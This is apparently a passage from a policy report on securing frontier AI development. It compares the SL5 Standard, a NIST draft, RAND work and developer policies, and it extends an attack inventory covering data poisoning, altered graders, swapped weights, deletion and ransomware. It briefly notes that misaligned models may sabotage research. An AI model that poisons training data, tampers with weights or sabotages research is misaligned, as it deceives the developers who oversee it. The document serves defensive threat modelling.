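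Both views can be right for different companies. A spy agency has little reason to point a microphone at a window if it can get the same information with a stolen password. Soundproofing becomes worth paying for once a company has blocked the easier routes, and RAND places it at roughly that stage.

Experts also disagreed about whether strict security justified the lost productivity, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and the loss substantial. RAND doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it leaves each developer to decide which methods are worth protecting.

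### Whether strict secrecy is worth the cost

The case for strict secrecy is that a thief can use a stolen method in every later model, and the developer can't take it back. RAND also warns that some methods could make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. If a stolen method did that, the developer's lost commercial lead would be a small part of the harm.

In an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Brundage doubts that protecting a large share of training methods is worth the possible harm to research. Brundage argues that AI research depends on conversation and wide access. If a company divides up information, fewer people work on each problem and progress may slow. No leading company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, Brundage adds, so one that slowed its own research too much would lose its lead even if nothing were stolen.

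Security that slows research could erase a developer's lead. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a rival, and both progress at the same rate. If security then slows the developer's research by 20 percent, the rival catches up in 15 months. With a 50 percent slowdown, it catches up in six. The 20 percent slowdown could still be worthwhile if the developer would otherwise lose its lead to theft within a year, but not if it could otherwise expect to keep its secrets for two years.

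Slower research matters less if every competitor accepts the same restrictions. Brundage suggests that governments and companies share the cost of developing security tools, which would reduce the disadvantage of acting first. But an agreement among American companies would not slow their foreign rivals.

Brundage also notes that people often change jobs and take secrets with them. Compartments can't stop this, but they reduce how much each person takes. If 15 percent of staff leave each year and 40 people know a method, about six of them will leave with it. If only eight people know it, about one will leave with it, and there is a 27 percent chance that none will. Confidentiality agreements may deter people from handing over documents, but a former employee can hardly avoid using general experience in a new job. If strict rules make researchers more likely to resign, they could increase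 the number of people who leave with secrets.

Brundage would put the most effort into protecting weights, for much the same reasons as RAND. He adds that computing hardware, which a thief needs to use a stolen method, is easier to govern than ideas. This argument is weaker when the thief is a state or a large company that already has the hardware.

Brundage and RAND disagree less than it first appears, since Brundage accepts that some methods deserve protection for a time and RAND does not recommend ISL4 or ISL5 for everything. The evidence supports ISL2 for nearly all unpublished methods, because it costs little and closes routes that even amateurs can use. ISL3 is easier to justify for methods that would stay valuable for years or could help people cause serious harm. The case for ISL4 and ISL5 is much less certain, because nobody has published measurements of how much they would slow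 AI research or how many thefts they would prevent.

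## How newer standards treat the missing threats

Since RAND published its inventory of weight theft in 2024, researchers and standards bodies have begun to address tampering, destruction and the theft of training methods. None of the main documents provides a list of attacks, feasibility ratings and defences for all three. The four documents in this table are all voluntary.

| Document | Tampering | Destruction | Theft of methods | Ratings of individual attacks |
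|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Integrity* | Defences and a proposal for three levels | Left to the market | Defences for data filters | None: it ranks attackers |
| *SL5 Standard* | Defences | A stated aim with few defences | A listed asset with some defences | None |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Named threats and general advice | Named threats, with advice mainly about faults | Brief mentions | None |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Only defences that also protect secrets | Very little | 44 attack vectors and five levels | Yes, in summary |

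### What the SL5 Standard sets out to protect

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the broadest aims of the four. The SL5 Task Force published this preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 after working with security staff from frontier developers, data centre companies and government. The group wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, warns on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

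RAND's inventory protects only the weights. The task force names four kinds of asset:

- models above a capability threshold that the developer sets
- research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models
- inputs, which can carry poison or backdoors
- outputs, which a rival can use for distillation

The stated objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all four, but the controls cover these objectives unevenly, partly because version 0.1 is incomplete. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The task force chose just over 40 controls that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It also expects developers to apply most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so a defence missing from this version may still be part of the finished standard.

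### Its controls against tampering

Tampering gets the most new material. The standard treats poisoned data like malicious software, and data from outside has to pass several checks before anyone can train on it:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems.
2. Automated detectors scan it for poison and other hostile content.
3. The system quarantines anything suspicious, and people review all of it or a sample.
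4. Only data that passes can move to the internal systems.
5. The developer records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can scan the data again when detectors improve.

The fifth step is especially useful against poison that current filters can't recognise. It won't prevent the first model from training on that poison, but if a better detector finds it later, the developer will know which data to remove and, with good provenance records, which models to distrust.

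The human review offers limited protection because people see only the data that the detectors have flagged or failed to process. Poisoned data like that in *Phantom Transfer* would pass undetected. The task force concedes that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The staging area also does not stop an employee from writing poisoned examples inside the network.

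The rules for code are stricter. The weights sit in isolated networks called weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. The AI chips themselves check signatures on code and firmware, so an attacker who controls the server around a chip still can't make it run unsigned code. Two people must approve operations on the weights. These rules would probably have stopped an intern from quietly editing PyTorch on one machine, as former colleagues allege happened at ByteDance.

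The standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Outside the enclaves, it lets AI models run experiments with code that has not passed full human review. These experiments run in confined environments with few privileges, which limits what malicious code can reach. But a sabotaged experiment can still produce a false result that leads researchers to train the next model badly. The task force acknowledges that misaligned models may sabotage research and says future revisions will probably address this more directly.

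Version 0.1 also has no control requiring developers to compare their weights with a signed reference hash. Its signature rules cover code and firmware, so someone with approved access could replace the weights without violating those rules. The general NIST catalogue includes checks for unauthorised changes to information, and a successor to version 0.1 could apply them to weights.

### Its controls for availability and training methods

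The standard offers little on availability beyond advice to buy critical components from several suppliers and to keep the source code and build scripts for custom components. It has no controls for backups or recovery, and some of its other measures make interruptions more likely.

Chips may respond to physical tampering by erasing sensitive data, so a false alarm could interrupt training. Each network link between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, a link is down for about 9 hours a year with one device and about 17.5 hours with two. The task force lists redundancy for these devices as an open question.

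Off-site backups would also be awkward, because weight enclaves at different sites are not allowed a direct network connection and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force discusses this rule as an obstacle to training one model across several sites, but it would also apply to copying checkpoints to a second site. A developer could still make these copies, but would have to move and guard disks each time.

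Training methods are too small for the limit on outbound data to prevent their theft. They are protected instead by keeping the wider network free of outside connections and by securing the buildings that house it. These buildings have soundproof walls, almost no windows and no wireless devices. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present.

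The task force bases these buildings on US government rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. The rules that apply depend on whether the developer wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of methods. The distinction is sensible, but version 0.1 does not list the rules that each choice requires. It also assigns clearance levels by a job's access to covered models and critical infrastructure. A researcher who knows a valuable training method but never handles the weights might therefore receive lighter vetting than an engineer who does handle them.

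### What NIST's draft names and leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson describe their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, as groundwork for later guidelines. They say that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. The draft names model theft, data poisoning, sabotage, denial of service and firmware tampering, and suggests some remedies, but it sets no levels and doesn't rate how feasible each attack is.

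The draft covers only the computing environment, which includes the systems for access, management, computation and storage. A related effort will cover the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff. This division matters most for availability, because an attacker who shuts down the cooling can stop a data centre without accessing any files. The draft mentions such attacks but leaves the defences to the other effort.

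Its own discussion of denial of service covers two further attacks. An attacker can flood a model with inputs that take unusually long to process, or cut off the stream of new data that a model is training on. Neither attack destroys anything, so service can resume once the attack stops.

To limit work lost to faults, Guo and Tomlinson recommend redundant hardware, checkpoints and software that restarts failed tasks. They don't discuss intruders who have permission to delete the checkpoints, although NIST's separate *Cybersecurity AI Profile* recommends backups. The draft barely covers theft of training methods, although it discusses distillation.

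The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. In late August, NIST's document history listed only Guo and Tomlinson's first version.

### Work in progress at RAND

The agenda for NIST's workshop on 22 and 23 July (NIST, 2026) includes two relevant talks by RAND researchers, "RAND SL3 Standard" and "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes". RAND does not appear to have published the SL3 standard. The second title suggests that RAND is now working on integrity, but it is unclear from the titles whether SL3 will cover more than weight theft.

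There are other signs that RAND's researchers are looking beyond theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". This goal is wider than that of the 2024 report, which Nevo also led, but the proposal does not list the attacks involved. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a list in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*. They identify 31 classes of weakness by working through an AI system part by part, from the training data to the user interface. This approach can include poisoned web pages, which RAND's inventory left out.

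### Borrowing from general security standards

Availability is missing mainly from the documents written for AI. NIST's general catalogue has a family of controls for backups and recovery. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that data centres start from the catalogue's set of controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs something different. The *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, matches threats such as poisoning and compromised outside models with controls from the same catalogue and discusses the risk that remains.

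Using these controls fills gaps quickly because many organisations already have them and auditors know how to check them. But a general instruction to keep backups doesn't specify how many copies of a frontier model are safe to keep or who should be able to delete them. The developer still has to reconcile that instruction with RAND's limits on copies, and none of the four documents in the first table explains how.

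### What developers have promised

Developers' own policies concentrate on weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments on model weight security in 11 companies' policies. It also found capability thresholds in nine, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon, at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

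Thresholds like these make sense for theft, because a more dangerous model does more harm if stolen. They are a poor guide to protection against deletion, where the damage depends on what the model cost to train and whether a backup exists. They may also come too late for tampering, since an attacker can poison the training data long before anyone can test the model's capabilities.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, calls for security measures that meet at least the goals of RAND's SL3. Since SL3 covers only weight theft, a company could comply with this wording even if one angry administrator were able to delete every checkpoint. Adding a sentence about altered and deleted models would fix the wording, but nobody has yet defined what SL3 means for tampering or deletion.

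The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement is broad enough to include tampering and destruction but does not mention either, so a developer that prepares only for theft could argue that it has complied.

### An extended inventory

The next table adds eight attacks to RAND's list. "No evidence" means no incident or experiment in earlier sections provides a usable figure. "None specific" means none of the four documents in the first table has a control aimed at the attack, although general security standards may help.

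| Attack | Asset | Least access needed | Sign that reveals it | Time to recover | Where a defence appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web pages | Pre-training data | None | Odd behaviour, if someone finds the trigger | No evidence | *SL5 Standard* |
| Poisoned post-training examples | Post-training data | A supplier's or employee's | Biased answers, or a suspicious source in the records | No evidence | *SL5 Standard*, for outside data only |
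| Altered training code | Training code | One researcher's account | A mismatch with the approved copy | No evidence | *SL5 Standard*, inside weight enclaves |
| Altered grader | Reward signal | Permission to edit the grader | A second grader disagrees | No evidence | None specific |
| Swapped or edited weights | Finished weights | Permission to overwrite the file | The hash does not match | About half an hour | Proposed in *AI Integrity* |
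| Deletion | Checkpoints | Permission to delete | Missing files | About 90 minutes with a recent backup | None specific |
| Encryption for ransom | Checkpoints and datasets | Control of a machine that can overwrite them | A ransom note | No evidence | None specific |
| Theft of a training method | Know-how | One employee's memory | Often none | The developer cannot undo it | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |

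The two recovery times come from Lablup's records of the Solar Open training run, where loading a checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes and a failure set training back about an hour on average. Those failures were accidental, and engineers still trusted the cluster. After an attack, engineers would also have to find the intruder and check the backup, so both figures are minimums. Recovery would also take longer for a larger model.

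The other six rows have no recovery time. For the first four attacks, the main unknown is how far back the developer has to go. Developers could produce better figures by rehearsing recovery from tampering as well as from hardware failures.

The access column shows how much access each attack requires, not how dangerous the attack is. Overwriting a weights file takes much more access than publishing a poisoned web page, but has a far more predictable effect.

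### One list or several

RAND gave training methods their own list of attacks and their own security levels. *AI Integrity* instead recommends addressing tampering together with theft, in one voluntary NIST standard for confidentiality and integrity. The standard would start with protection against attackers in RAND's OC3 class and add OC4 and OC5 as the technology matures. It would cover data provenance, control of model versions, approval by several people, and checks that the model in service is the authorised one.

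The argument for a single standard is that it would give companies clearer guidance than several competing ones. Many defences would also appear in every version, since an insider programme, for example, can catch either a thief or a saboteur. But standards can share a list of defences without using a single score, which can mislead.

Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of stealing an administrator's password. With the password, the attacker has an 80 percent chance of deleting the weights, but only a 5 percent chance of copying them before someone notices, because outbound data is limited. The overall chance of success is therefore 24 percent for deletion and 1.5 percent for theft. On RAND's scale, a score of 2 starts at 20 percent, so deletion scores 2 and theft scores 1. Under RAND's rule, this class of attacker would justify a defence against deletion but not against theft.

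A single scale of security levels also implies that each step up improves security in every respect. RAND's own SL5 does not, because it bars developers from recovering lost keys. Moving from SL4 to SL5 therefore protects a developer better against theft but leaves it, in that respect, more vulnerable to destruction.

Amateurs can publish poisoned web pages, so RAND's rule would require a defence at SL1 if experts judged that an amateur had more than a 20 percent chance of success. But the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states that no adequate detector exists even for SL5. To be accurate, a standard would have to leave the SL1 entry for this threat empty or define the level by something developers can achieve, such as keeping complete provenance records.

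Standards should probably use one list of ways attackers can get in, but rate each asset's protection against theft, tampering and destruction separately. A developer could then report level 4 against theft, level 2 against tampering and level 3 against destruction, for example. The destruction levels could also set a time limit for recovery, such as resuming training within two days of losing every online copy. Training methods would usually need only a theft rating, but experiment records would need all three.

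Someone would have to supply the scores, and the exercises that *AI Integrity* proposes could help. Teams from US intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. Specialist companies would try to sabotage or subvert a model, starting with full access and knowledge of the defences, then repeating the attack with less of each until the developer could stop it. They would work on a replica to avoid ruining a real training run, though this makes the results less realistic. *AI Integrity* offers no method for testing poisoned web pages this way, because the poison has to survive all of training before anyone can tell whether it worked.
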